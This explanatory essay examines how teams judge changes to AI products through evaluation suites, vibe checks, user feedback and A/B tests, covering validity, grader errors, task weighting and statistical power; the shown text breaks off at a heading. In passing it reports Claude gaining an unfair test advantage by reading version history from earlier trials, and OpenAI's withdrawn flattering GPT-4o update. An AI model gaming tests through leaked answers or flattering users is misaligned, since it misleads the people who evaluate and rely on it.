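# Evaluation suites, vibe checks and user feedback as guides to the quality of AI products

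## Three ways to judge whether a change to an AI product is good

Companies that build products on large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often change those products by swapping in a newer model, rewording an instruction or adjusting a setting. Each time, they have to decide whether the new version is better than the current one. Some teams run a fixed set of tests, some try the product and trust their judgement, and some look at what users say and do. Teams disagree about which of these methods deserves the most weight.

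Suppose an engineer has cut the system prompt of a general-purpose chat assistant to a fifth of its old length, and the team must decide whether to ship the shorter version. A system prompt is text that the developer writes and the software places before every conversation, so one edit can affect the whole product. The prompt sets out what product the model is part of, how it should behave and what it should avoid. Some instructions are broad, such as "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user", which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded from ChatGPT. Others are very specific. The instructions for OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which Willison (2026) quoted, forbade talk of goblins, raccoons and pigeons unless they were clearly relevant to the request.

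A shorter prompt costs less, because providers charge for each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model reads or writes. Long prompts also distract the model. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, advises developers to look for the smallest set of useful tokens that gets the behaviour they want. Its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes removing over 80% of the system prompt in Claude Code, its programming assistant, for its newest models with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". For instance, Anthropic replaced an instruction to write no code comments by default with one to match the surrounding code. *Using GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, reports that with leaner prompts, scores on a sample of internal coding tests rose by roughly 10–15% and token use fell by 41–66%.

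Those are results for coding, where a grader can run the program to see whether it works, and even there tests can miss the harm done by a small edit. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026 to cap the length of replies. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked whether the team could be sure that a change to the system prompt improved the output. "We don't have complete confidence," Cat Wu answered. A chat assistant is even harder to judge, because people ask it for things like recipes and condolence letters, which a grader can't check by running a program.

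### Why one comparison settles little

One can ask the assistant the same question under both prompts and compare the answers, but the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software samples one, meaning it picks at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which should make every run identical.

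In practice, a model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation mainly to how busy the server is. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Even a tiny discrepancy can change which token ranks highest, and the texts diverge from that token on. Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B, an open model, at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). The first divergence appeared around the 103rd token. When the engineers kept the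 order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 completions matched.

If the shortened prompt produces a worse answer to one question, the cause may be the edit or random variation in the model's answers. The team needs more evidence, which it can get from evaluation suites, vibe checks and user feedback.

### Tests, trying it out, and users

An evaluation suite, usually called "evals", is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which a team runs on each version of a model or product to compare them. Here the team would give the assistant the same stored questions several times under each prompt, old and new, and score all the answers in the same way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial and the logic that scores it a grader. The grader can be ordinary code (such as a check that the reply is under the word limit), a person, or an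 LLM judge, which is a language model that grades the outputs of another model or product. The result is a score for each version and a list of the tasks that the old prompt passed and the new one fails. A change that makes some part of a product worse is a regression, and a rise in the average score can hide it.

Once an evaluation suite exists, a team can run it after every edit without involving users. Most of the work is in building it. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. *AI Evals*, a hamel.dev guide that grew out of a course for engineers and product managers, reports that suites often grow to 100 examples or more, and that an LLM judge needs 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure it is meant to detect. It also reports that evaluation and error analysis took 60–80% of development time on its writers' own projects, and that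 most of this effort goes into reading outputs and understanding failures rather than writing automatic checks.

A vibe check is an informal assessment in which people use a model or product on tasks they choose and judge it by criteria they need not write down. An engineer who spends an hour chatting with the shortened version and decides that it has become curt has done a vibe check. The input is whatever the engineer thought of asking, and the output is an impression or a preference, perhaps with a telling example. This takes much less staff time, from a few minutes to some days. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical people, and found that 82% had tested models in this way. More formal human grading is similar, since hired raters also judge by eye, only in larger numbers, a point that *Human evals are outsourced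 vibe checks* makes in its title.

Dogfooding, in which staff regularly use the product they build, extends the vibe check to weeks of real work and can also produce usage data. Wu told Willison that Anthropic gives new Claude Code features to its employees first, and that a feature must reach a set number of active users and a set level of retention among them before Anthropic releases it to the public.

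User feedback includes what users report, such as ratings and complaints, and what they do, such as coming back or abandoning a session halfway. It includes requests that nobody on the team would have thought to try. However, Anthropic describes user reports as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, and says they rarely come with an explanation. A rise in complaints after the prompt change could also have another cause, such as an outage.

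The team can isolate the effect of the edit with an A/B test, a live experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. The test takes time and traffic, and some users get the worse version while it runs. Anthropic puts the wait at days or weeks. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed assistant at Meta on which each reading takes seven days. A typical experiment there can tell apart only a handful of the candidates that teams would like to compare, so a team with thirty possible wordings of a prompt can't test them all this way.

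Large companies tend to use all three. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release process that includes evaluation suites, long hands-on sessions by in-house experts, which staff call "vibe checks", and small A/B tests. The hard part is deciding which results to believe when they conflict.

### What people mean by "evals"

Some of the disagreement is over the word "evals", which can mean either public benchmarks or product evals. A public benchmark is an evaluation suite published for comparing models in general, such as the well-known GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Product evals are an evaluation suite that a team builds for its own product and users. The example in hamel.dev is an agent, a model that acts through software tools, that cancels orders. Its product evals might check that it picked the right order and that it waited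 for the cancellation to go through before confirming it to the customer. A high GPQA score is little evidence of either, because the benchmark doesn't test the model on the shop's systems.

Public benchmarks are even less help to the team with the shortened prompt, because the edit doesn't change the model or its published scores.

An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly lists ways people use the word "evals". Someone who says "We should build evals" usually wants LLM judges, while someone who asks how a new model's evals look is asking about benchmarks. The article also quotes the slogan "Evals are dead; A/B testing is key", which favors online evaluation, run on live traffic, over offline evaluation, run on stored tasks before release. An argument against one of these kinds of evaluation may not apply to the others. For example, evidence that leaderboards are a poor guide to real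 use doesn't show that a team's own suite is a poor guide too.

Both offline and online evaluation can use automatic scoring or human opinion. An LLM judge can grade live conversations, and a vibe check usually happens before release, without stored tasks. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a common way of combining the two stages. The version that does best on stored tasks handles a small share of live traffic, say ten percent, while the system scores both it and the current version. The new version takes over if it still performs well, and the system withdraws it automatically if it does worse. The live stage is there because a fix can do well on a curated set and then fail on the unusual documents that real users bring.

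### Measuring the right thing, and predicting the right thing

Two different faults can make a score useless, and psychologists who design tests have long had names for the properties at stake.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GSM8K, a benchmark meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Models answer school mathematics word problems and are scored on whether their answers exactly match the right numbers. A model that had memorized the answers in training would score well without reasoning, so the test would lack construct validity for that model. The paper's 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world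 tasks.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts a later result that matters, such as success in real use. Bean and colleagues treat it as one aspect of construct validity, but keeping it separate helps when deciding whether to ship. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives the example of a customer-support agent whose evaluation suite grades whether each reply resolves the ticket correctly under company policy. The result that matters is whether the customer's problem goes away, with no hand-off to a human and no second contact within seven days. The suite could measure correctness under the policy perfectly and still predict that result badly, because correct replies might confuse customers and lead them to write in again.

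What the score has to predict also matters. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) defines predictive validity as the correlation between a system's rank on the test and its rank outside it, which suits a team choosing among several systems. The team with the shortened prompt has a narrower question, which Schultzberg states as the probability that the true effect on users is zero or negative, given the observed change in score. If that probability is small enough, the team can ship the change based on the suite alone, and if the probability of a positive effect is equally small, it can drop the change. Otherwise it needs an A/B test. To estimate these probabilities, a team needs a record of how comparable past changes affected both the suite score and users. A suite that ranks very different models correctly could still fail to predict the effect of a prompt edit, because that is a much smaller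 and different kind of change.

### What "better" can mean

All of this assumes the team knows what result it wants. "Real-world quality" has at least four meanings, and a change can improve quality in one sense while harming it in another.

Task success means the user got the task done, as when a support ticket stays closed, while satisfaction means the user liked the experience. The two can easily differ. Wu told Willison that people really dislike it when Claude Code suggests that it is time to go to sleep, or finishes two parts out of five and asks whether to continue. A suite that checked only the finished code could miss both.

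Retention is whether people keep using the product. Companies like it because they can count it, but it is an ambiguous sign of quality. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours, as a stand-in for engagement over a week. But a user may have no reason to return that afternoon if the first answer was complete, and may be back in ten minutes to try again if it was bad. Li and colleagues warn that a badly chosen target gives "a precise score for the wrong construct".

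Long-term benefit, meaning whether people are better off for having used the product, is the hardest of the four to observe, because a week-long experiment ends long before most of the consequences arrive. It can also conflict with satisfaction, as with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 although the users who tried it had seemed to like it. A shorter system prompt could plausibly improve some of the four and worsen others. If the deleted lines had told the assistant to challenge doubtful plans, users might enjoy the new version more but benefit less from it.

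### The dispute

People disagree most about open-ended products, where users may ask for almost anything and many different answers can be good. Some argue that evaluation suites create false confidence in these products, because a team can test only for the requests it foresees and the criteria it can put into words. Its score may then rise while the product gets no better for users. Anthropic recommends suites but lists this danger among their drawbacks when the tasks don't match real usage. Others reply that judgement alone can't show whether a product is improving, because impressions rest on few cases, vary from person to person and leave no baseline for the next version. Anthropic also warns that when users report that such a product feels worse, a team without a suite is "flying blind" and can only guess and check.

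## How an evaluation suite turns quality into a score

An evaluation suite reduces what a product does to one or a few numbers. A team chooses tasks, sets up the environment in which the product runs, decides what counts as a good result, grades the outputs and averages the grades. Each step loses information about quality, and any step can make a worse product score higher than a better one.

### Choosing the tasks

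A change affects the score only if a task in the suite tests the behaviour that changed. Suppose the lines cut from the chat assistant's system prompt had told it to ask what other medicines a user takes before recommending one. If no task involves medicines, the score won't reflect the harm, but it will still rise if the shorter prompt improves the assistant's answers to tasks in the suite.

Anthropic recommends real failures as the first source of tasks. But if the suite contains only tasks that the old prompt failed, the new prompt can't score lower than the old one, even if it does worse on tasks the old prompt handled well. Anthropic addresses this with a separate set of regression tasks, which the product already passes nearly every time, so a drop in the score shows that something has broken.

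A suite can also be lopsided in the behaviour it rewards. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its chat product, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. If the tests had included only the first kind, an assistant that searched before every reply would have got full marks.

Teams that have no users yet often ask a language model to write the tasks. The hamel.dev guide suggests listing the ways requests vary (for a recipe app, these might be diet, cuisine and complexity) and generating requests for many combinations. This covers unusual cases, but a team needs records of real use to learn how common a failure is. *Evals Are Broken, Use Them Anyway* (Khan, 2026) describes how Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, paid users who had agreed to share their work, then put a lot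 of manual effort into turning the messy records into tasks that another agent could attempt. Some information probably still goes missing, because people who agree to share may do different work from people who refuse, and the messiest requests are the hardest to turn into tasks.

### Fixing the environment

A model always runs as part of a larger system, and an evaluation score measures that whole system. A chat assistant has a system prompt, a search tool and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations. An agent also has a computer with limited memory, a time limit and a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions.

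Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how much computing resources affect an agent's score. The engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark of command-line jobs such as building the Linux kernel, and changed only the resources available to each task. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, the agent began to solve tasks it would otherwise have failed, for example by installing large software packages. On one statistics task, some models start by installing the standard Python data-science libraries, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others code the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. A team that tests on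 servers with ample resources could therefore pick a version that fails on its users' smaller machines.

Changing the scaffold can matter even more. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The environment can also leak answers. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials. A model that is better at finding such leftovers would score higher without being better at the work.

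Other faults make a product look worse than it is. Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 of its tasks in May, and models then solved several of them for the first time. The largest gains came on tasks where drift, unsuitable resource limits or faulty specifications had caused the failures.

### Setting the criteria

Next the team has to define a good result. O'Reilly points out that a word like "helpfulness" is too vague, because a helpful support bot is brief and solves the problem quickly, while a helpful legal assistant is thorough and explains the nuances. The team needs a rubric that spells out what earns a good or bad grade in its own product, and the score won't reflect any quality the rubric leaves out.

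Anthropic advises teams to write tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. This makes grades consistent, but it also favours qualities that are easy to agree on, such as length, over ones like tact, where experts may differ for good reasons. If a shorter prompt made condolence letters colder but kept more of them under the word limit, a suite that checked only length would record an improvement.

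The hamel.dev guide recommends grading replies as pass or fail rather than on a scale from 1 to 5, because reviewers disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to choose middle scores. But with pass or fail, a barely acceptable reply counts as much as an excellent one. A new version of a product that made ten excellent replies barely acceptable and fixed a single failure would score higher than the old one. To avoid this, the guide suggests breaking a quality into smaller checks, such as whether each of five expected facts appears in the answer.

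### Grading the outputs

A grader can reject good work or accept bad work, even in coding, where tests can run the program. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks drawn from the history of software projects. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of them broken. Experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, so they failed correct solutions, while others checked too little and passed incomplete ones. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty and has withdrawn its advice to use the benchmark.

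Such faults can affect scores more than the differences a team wants to measure. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After a researcher fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%.

A grader may still rank two versions correctly if its errors affect both equally, but the ranking goes wrong when those errors favour one version's habits. Anthropic describes a case in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Some tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction failed, and models that ignored it did better. LLM judges can also have such biases, which a team can look for by comparing their verdicts with human ones. Anthropic advises against trusting any grader's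 scores until someone has read some of the transcripts.

### Averaging, and the mix of tasks

A team that tries each task several times has to combine the results into one score. One common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose product A always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest, while product B has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. B scores higher on pass@3 (93.6% to 80%), but A scores higher on pass^3 (80% to 21.6%). A is better for a user who asks once and acts on the answer, because it succeeds 80% of the time rather than 60%, but a team that reported pass@3 would choose B.

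The team then averages over tasks. If the tasks fall into types, the overall score is

Q = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … = Σ wₖqₖ

where qₖ is the success rate on tasks of type k, and wₖ is the share of tasks that are of that type, so that the shares add up to 1. The success rates depend on the product. In a suite, the shares depend on whoever assembled it.

Suppose a change raises success on short tasks from 80% to 84% and lowers it on long tasks from 60% to 50%. In a suite where 90% of the tasks are short, the score rises from 78% (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60) to 80.6% (0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 50). If only 40% of users' tasks are short, the success rate across their tasks falls from 68% to 63.6%.

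| Task mix | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Suite, 90% short tasks | 78 | 80.6 |
| Live traffic, 40% short tasks | 68 | 63.6 |

The score in this example can mislead even if every grade is correct, and adding more tasks in the same proportions wouldn't fix that. If w is the share of short tasks, Q changes by 4w − 10(1 − w), or 14w − 10 points, so the change raises the score only when w is above about 71%. It's easy to create an imbalance by accident, since short tasks take less time to write, run and grade.

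Published benchmarks also differ in their mix of subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, a 2025 paper, sorted the questions in dozens of benchmarks by subject. Humanities and social science made up 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena and more than half of those in MMLU, although people use both to summarise a model's general ability. The researchers also tested 15 open models, and in 29.5% of the pairs, the model that did better on science questions did worse on questions about art and sports.

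Difficulty creates the same problem. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) work out when it can reverse a ranking. They place every question on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 1. Let W be the average distance that the benchmark's questions would have to move along the scale to match the tester's intended mix, and let L be the fastest rate at which the gap between two models changes with difficulty. The gap on the benchmark then differs from the gap under the intended mix by at most L × W. If the gap under the intended mix is larger than L × W, the benchmark ranks the two models correctly. Of 25 popular benchmarks, 10 had a W of at least 0.10 when compared with an even spread of difficulty. An even spread is only a neutral default, so this doesn't show that those 10 are wrong for any particular product. Sun and colleagues also prove that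 a benchmark can miss an improvement confined to a range of difficulty where it has no questions, however often the tester repeats it. By the same logic, it can miss a loss in that range.

An obvious fix is to weight each kind of task in the suite by its share of live traffic. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes estimating these shares from usage logs. It argues that a benchmark which counts every region of the task space equally will overstate a model's reliability, because users spend more time in the large regions between the points where the model is reliable. In the simplest version of its mathematics, users face twice the average uncertainty that the benchmark shows. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the weight of each question until the benchmark matches people's preferences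 between models. In experiments with 4,576 models and six benchmarks, the adjusted weights could rank models that had not been used to set them. However, the basic method needs more models and questions than a product team comparing two prompts has.

Reweighting can't supply a success rate for a type of task the suite leaves out. It also assumes that the short tasks in the suite resemble the short tasks users bring. A team can at least report a separate score for each type, which would have shown the ten-point loss on long tasks in the example above.

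### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Bean and colleagues systematically reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then selected 445 by hand. For each article, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire on what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its authors claimed based on the results.

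There were weaknesses at each of these points, and nearly every article had at least one. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". In choosing tasks, 12.3% of articles relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. The paper illustrates the risk with an exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that borrows its questions won't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The most common scoring method was exact matching against a stored answer, which 81.3% of benchmarks used at least in part. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

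These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read a random sample of 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review covers only academic benchmarks. It excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review and the private suites that product teams build, which may be better or worse.

Bean and colleagues judged benchmarks by how they were designed and described. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, instead ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and looked at the results. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models similarly, and their rankings should match more closely than those of a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, but often the match was no closer. A shared scoring format was a better predictor of similar rankings than being meant to measure the same thing.

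A score can improve for the wrong reason. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by BBQ accuracy followed rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore raise the score by improving the model's reasoning without reducing its prejudice. The evidence is weaker for the overlap between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, because a generally better model will do well on both even if they measure different skills.

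### Why open-ended products are harder to test

An evaluation suite works well for some products, such as one that extracts the signing date from contracts. The team can draw a random sample of the contracts customers upload, have someone mark the date in each, and write a few lines of code to compare the product's answers with the marked dates. Each contract has one right answer, getting it right is most of what customers want, and the product does the job in one step. Once the team has allowed for different date formats and decided how to handle contracts signed on two different days, the average score is a fair estimate of how often the product works.

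A general chat assistant has none of these advantages. First, nobody can list the inputs. O'Reilly compares a hotel website, where visitors choose dates from a calendar and a city from a menu, with a chat window where someone asks for a pet-friendly hotel in Austin, under $200, near downtown "but not too noisy". Engineers can anticipate almost every path through the website's form, but in a chat, people ask whether they can return a product if the dog chewed the box, or mention a missing parcel and a house move in the same message. Their requests also change as they learn what the product can do, so a suite that matched live traffic in the first month may no longer match it by the sixth.

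Many different answers can be good, as with a condolence letter, so a suite can't grade an output by comparing it with a single stored reply. A strict grader will fail some good letters, and one loose enough to accept them all will probably pass some bad ones.

Quality also has many dimensions. For a support conversation, Anthropic suggests checking whether the ticket was resolved, whether it took fewer than ten turns and whether the tone was right. To combine these checks into one score, someone has to decide how much tone matters relative to resolving the ticket. The hamel.dev guide avoids weights by scoring the share of examples that pass every check. A clumsy phrase then counts as much as a wrong refund, so the guide suggests separate rates for failures that should block a release and failures that the team can tolerate.

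Conversations with many turns are harder to test than single questions. In a stored conversation, the user's second message responds to what the old version said. If the new version opens with a question, the stored message won't answer it, and the rest of the conversation is unrealistic. Testers therefore often have a second language model play the user, but Epoch AI notes that the choice of this model can have a sizable effect on the score. Errors also accumulate. An assistant that handles each turn correctly 95% of the time would score 95% on a suite of single questions, but if the turns are independent, it would get through ten of them without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

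### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people change their criteria while they grade, and named this criteria drift. They gave nine practitioners a tool that suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades on sample outputs, and then picks the automatic checks that agree best with those grades. The supplied task was to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. The criteria changed even though this task is much closer to finding dates in contracts than to open-ended chat.

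Some participants added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't imagined. Others reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs decided that most entities being proper nouns was enough. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag #Nike into "Nike", and had to work out whether the rule against hashtags forbade that. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to discover their criteria.

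The study was small. It recruited participants through a Twitter post and gave each of them up to 40 minutes with one unfamiliar tool. It shows that drift happens, but not how common it is or how much it changes scores. The hamel.dev guide, which draws on a course that Shankar helps to teach, also reports drift in practice. A team might write a rule that its support agent must pass refunds to a human, and realise how frustrating customers find the process only after reading several conversations.

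In the refund case, the team has learned something about what users need. In the proper-noun case, it is harder to tell whether the participants had discovered what they wanted or had lowered their standards to suit the model's output. Lowered standards are another way for a worse product to score higher. If a team grades the old prompt's answers on Monday and the new prompt's on Friday, and becomes more lenient in between, the new prompt will seem better even if its answers are no better.

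The team can guard against this by keeping the outputs and grading both versions again under the final criteria, in mixed order. Terminal-Bench now builds a similar rule into its version numbers. If the tasks or the environment change, testers must run everything again, but if only the grader changes, they can regrade the outputs they have. Regrading can't help when the criteria change because people have found new uses for the product, since the stored tasks don't include those uses. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica asks whether testing can ever become stable under these conditions, given that OpenAI hadn't expected people to turn to its models for emotional support as much as they do.

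## How large a change a suite or a tester can detect

Even with well-chosen tasks and correct grading, a suite's score depends partly on chance. The suite holds only a few hundred of the many tasks users might bring, and the product may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. A team can detect a change in quality only if its effect on the score is larger than this chance variation. The same limit applies to people who try the product by hand.

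### The error in a pass rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a suite as a random draw from a much larger pool. The team wants to know the pass rate over the whole pool, and the suite's score is an estimate of it. The standard error is the typical distance between the two. For tasks graded pass or fail, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. If the chat assistant passes 210 of 300 tasks, p is 0.7 and the standard error is 2.6 points. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 75%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

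Suppose the team runs the shortened prompt on a different set of 300 tasks and it scores 67%. Both scores contain error, so the standard error of the difference is larger, √(2.6² + 2.6²), or about 3.7 points. A gap of 3 points or more would appear about 42% of the time even if the prompt hadn't changed. The team can't tell whether the 3-point drop is real, though it is as large as the one Anthropic's broader tests eventually found in Claude Code.

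To plan a better test, the team has to choose two probabilities. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real change of a given size, usually 80%. The number of tasks needed for each version is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

where δ is the size of the change, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a 3-point change near a pass rate of 70%, that gives about 3,660 tasks per version. With 300, the power is only about 13%.

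### Giving both versions the same tasks

The team can detect a much smaller difference by running both prompts on the same tasks, which is called a paired comparison. Task difficulty then affects both prompts and largely cancels out, whereas with different tasks one prompt may get an easier set.

In a paired comparison, only the tasks on which the results differ show which prompt is better. Say that the old prompt alone passes 20 of the 300 tasks and the new prompt alone passes 11, a drop of 3 points. If the prompts were equally good, each of those 31 tasks would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 11 would occur about 15% of the time. This calculation, known as McNemar's test, therefore gives only weak evidence against the new prompt.

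The required number of tasks now depends on d, the share of tasks on which the two versions disagree:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²)/δ²

If the versions' results differ on 10% of tasks, the team needs about 860 tasks to detect a 3-point drop. The table gives the number needed for drops of other sizes, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power.

| True drop | Different tasks for each version | Same tasks, 20% disagreement | Same tasks, 10% disagreement |
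|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33,000 | 15,700 | 7,800 |
| 3 points | 3,660 | 1,740 | 860 |
| 5 points | 1,320 | 620 | 310 |
| 10 points | 330 | 150 | 70 |

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found a similar reduction in real data. Across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, pairing typically cut the required number of questions by a factor of 2.15. Even so, the MMLU-Pro benchmark's 12,032 questions were too few to separate 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in its top ten at this standard.

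A disagreement rate of 10% may be optimistic, because even two runs of the same prompt will disagree on some tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found, as a rule of thumb, that when each model answers each question once, the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. At a pass rate of 70%, the two would disagree on about 21% of tasks, and the team would need about 1,830 tasks. The team can measure its own disagreement rate by running the old prompt twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise.

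Running each task several times and averaging the results removes some of this noise. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Detecting a small improvement in an agent may take many repeated runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Over ten runs of an identical set-up, the highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. In one pair of runs, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. Only the second run fixed the bug. For a set-up with typical variation,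 Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each version, and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

Those figures cover only the variation between runs on the same 500 tasks. No matter how often a team repeats its suite, it needs more tasks to learn whether the new prompt would also have won on a different set.

### Why the usual error bars are often too small

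The formulas above assume that each task is an independent draw, but many suites contain groups of similar tasks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the resulting loss of precision on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many mathematics problems from each template by changing details. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates.

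Teams that turn a few real failures into many similar tasks measure the pass rate less precisely than they would with the same number of independent tasks. Using groups of m similar tasks increases the variance of the score by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results within a group. For GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74. If a team wrote ten equally similar variants of each of 30 failures, its 300 tasks would measure the pass rate about as precisely as 39 independent ones. Tasks that share a source aren't always so alike. In SWE-bench Verified, where tasks are grouped by software project, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 chosen at random.

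The formula can also mislead when a suite is very small. If the assistant passes all 20 tasks, the standard error comes out as zero, as though the team knew the true pass rate exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend methods designed for small samples, such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 84% to 100%. Pairing doesn't overcome the limits of a small suite either. With 50 tasks and 10% disagreement, the two prompts' results differ on five tasks. Even if the new prompt loses all five, a fair coin would give such a one-sided result one time in sixteen, which misses the 5% standard. A suite of the size Anthropic suggests starting with can therefore reveal large faults, but not small differences between prompts.

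More tasks don't help if the grader is biased, because the standard error measures only random error. An LLM judge biased towards long replies will give higher scores to whichever prompt produces them, and adding tasks makes the false result look more certain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that high agreement between a judge and human graders doesn't prevent false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect. Arawjo proposes having people grade a subset of the outputs (at least 15), using their grades to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting both the scores and the error bars.

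The combined effect of these faults can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the true standard error would be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported one.

### What a tester can detect by hand

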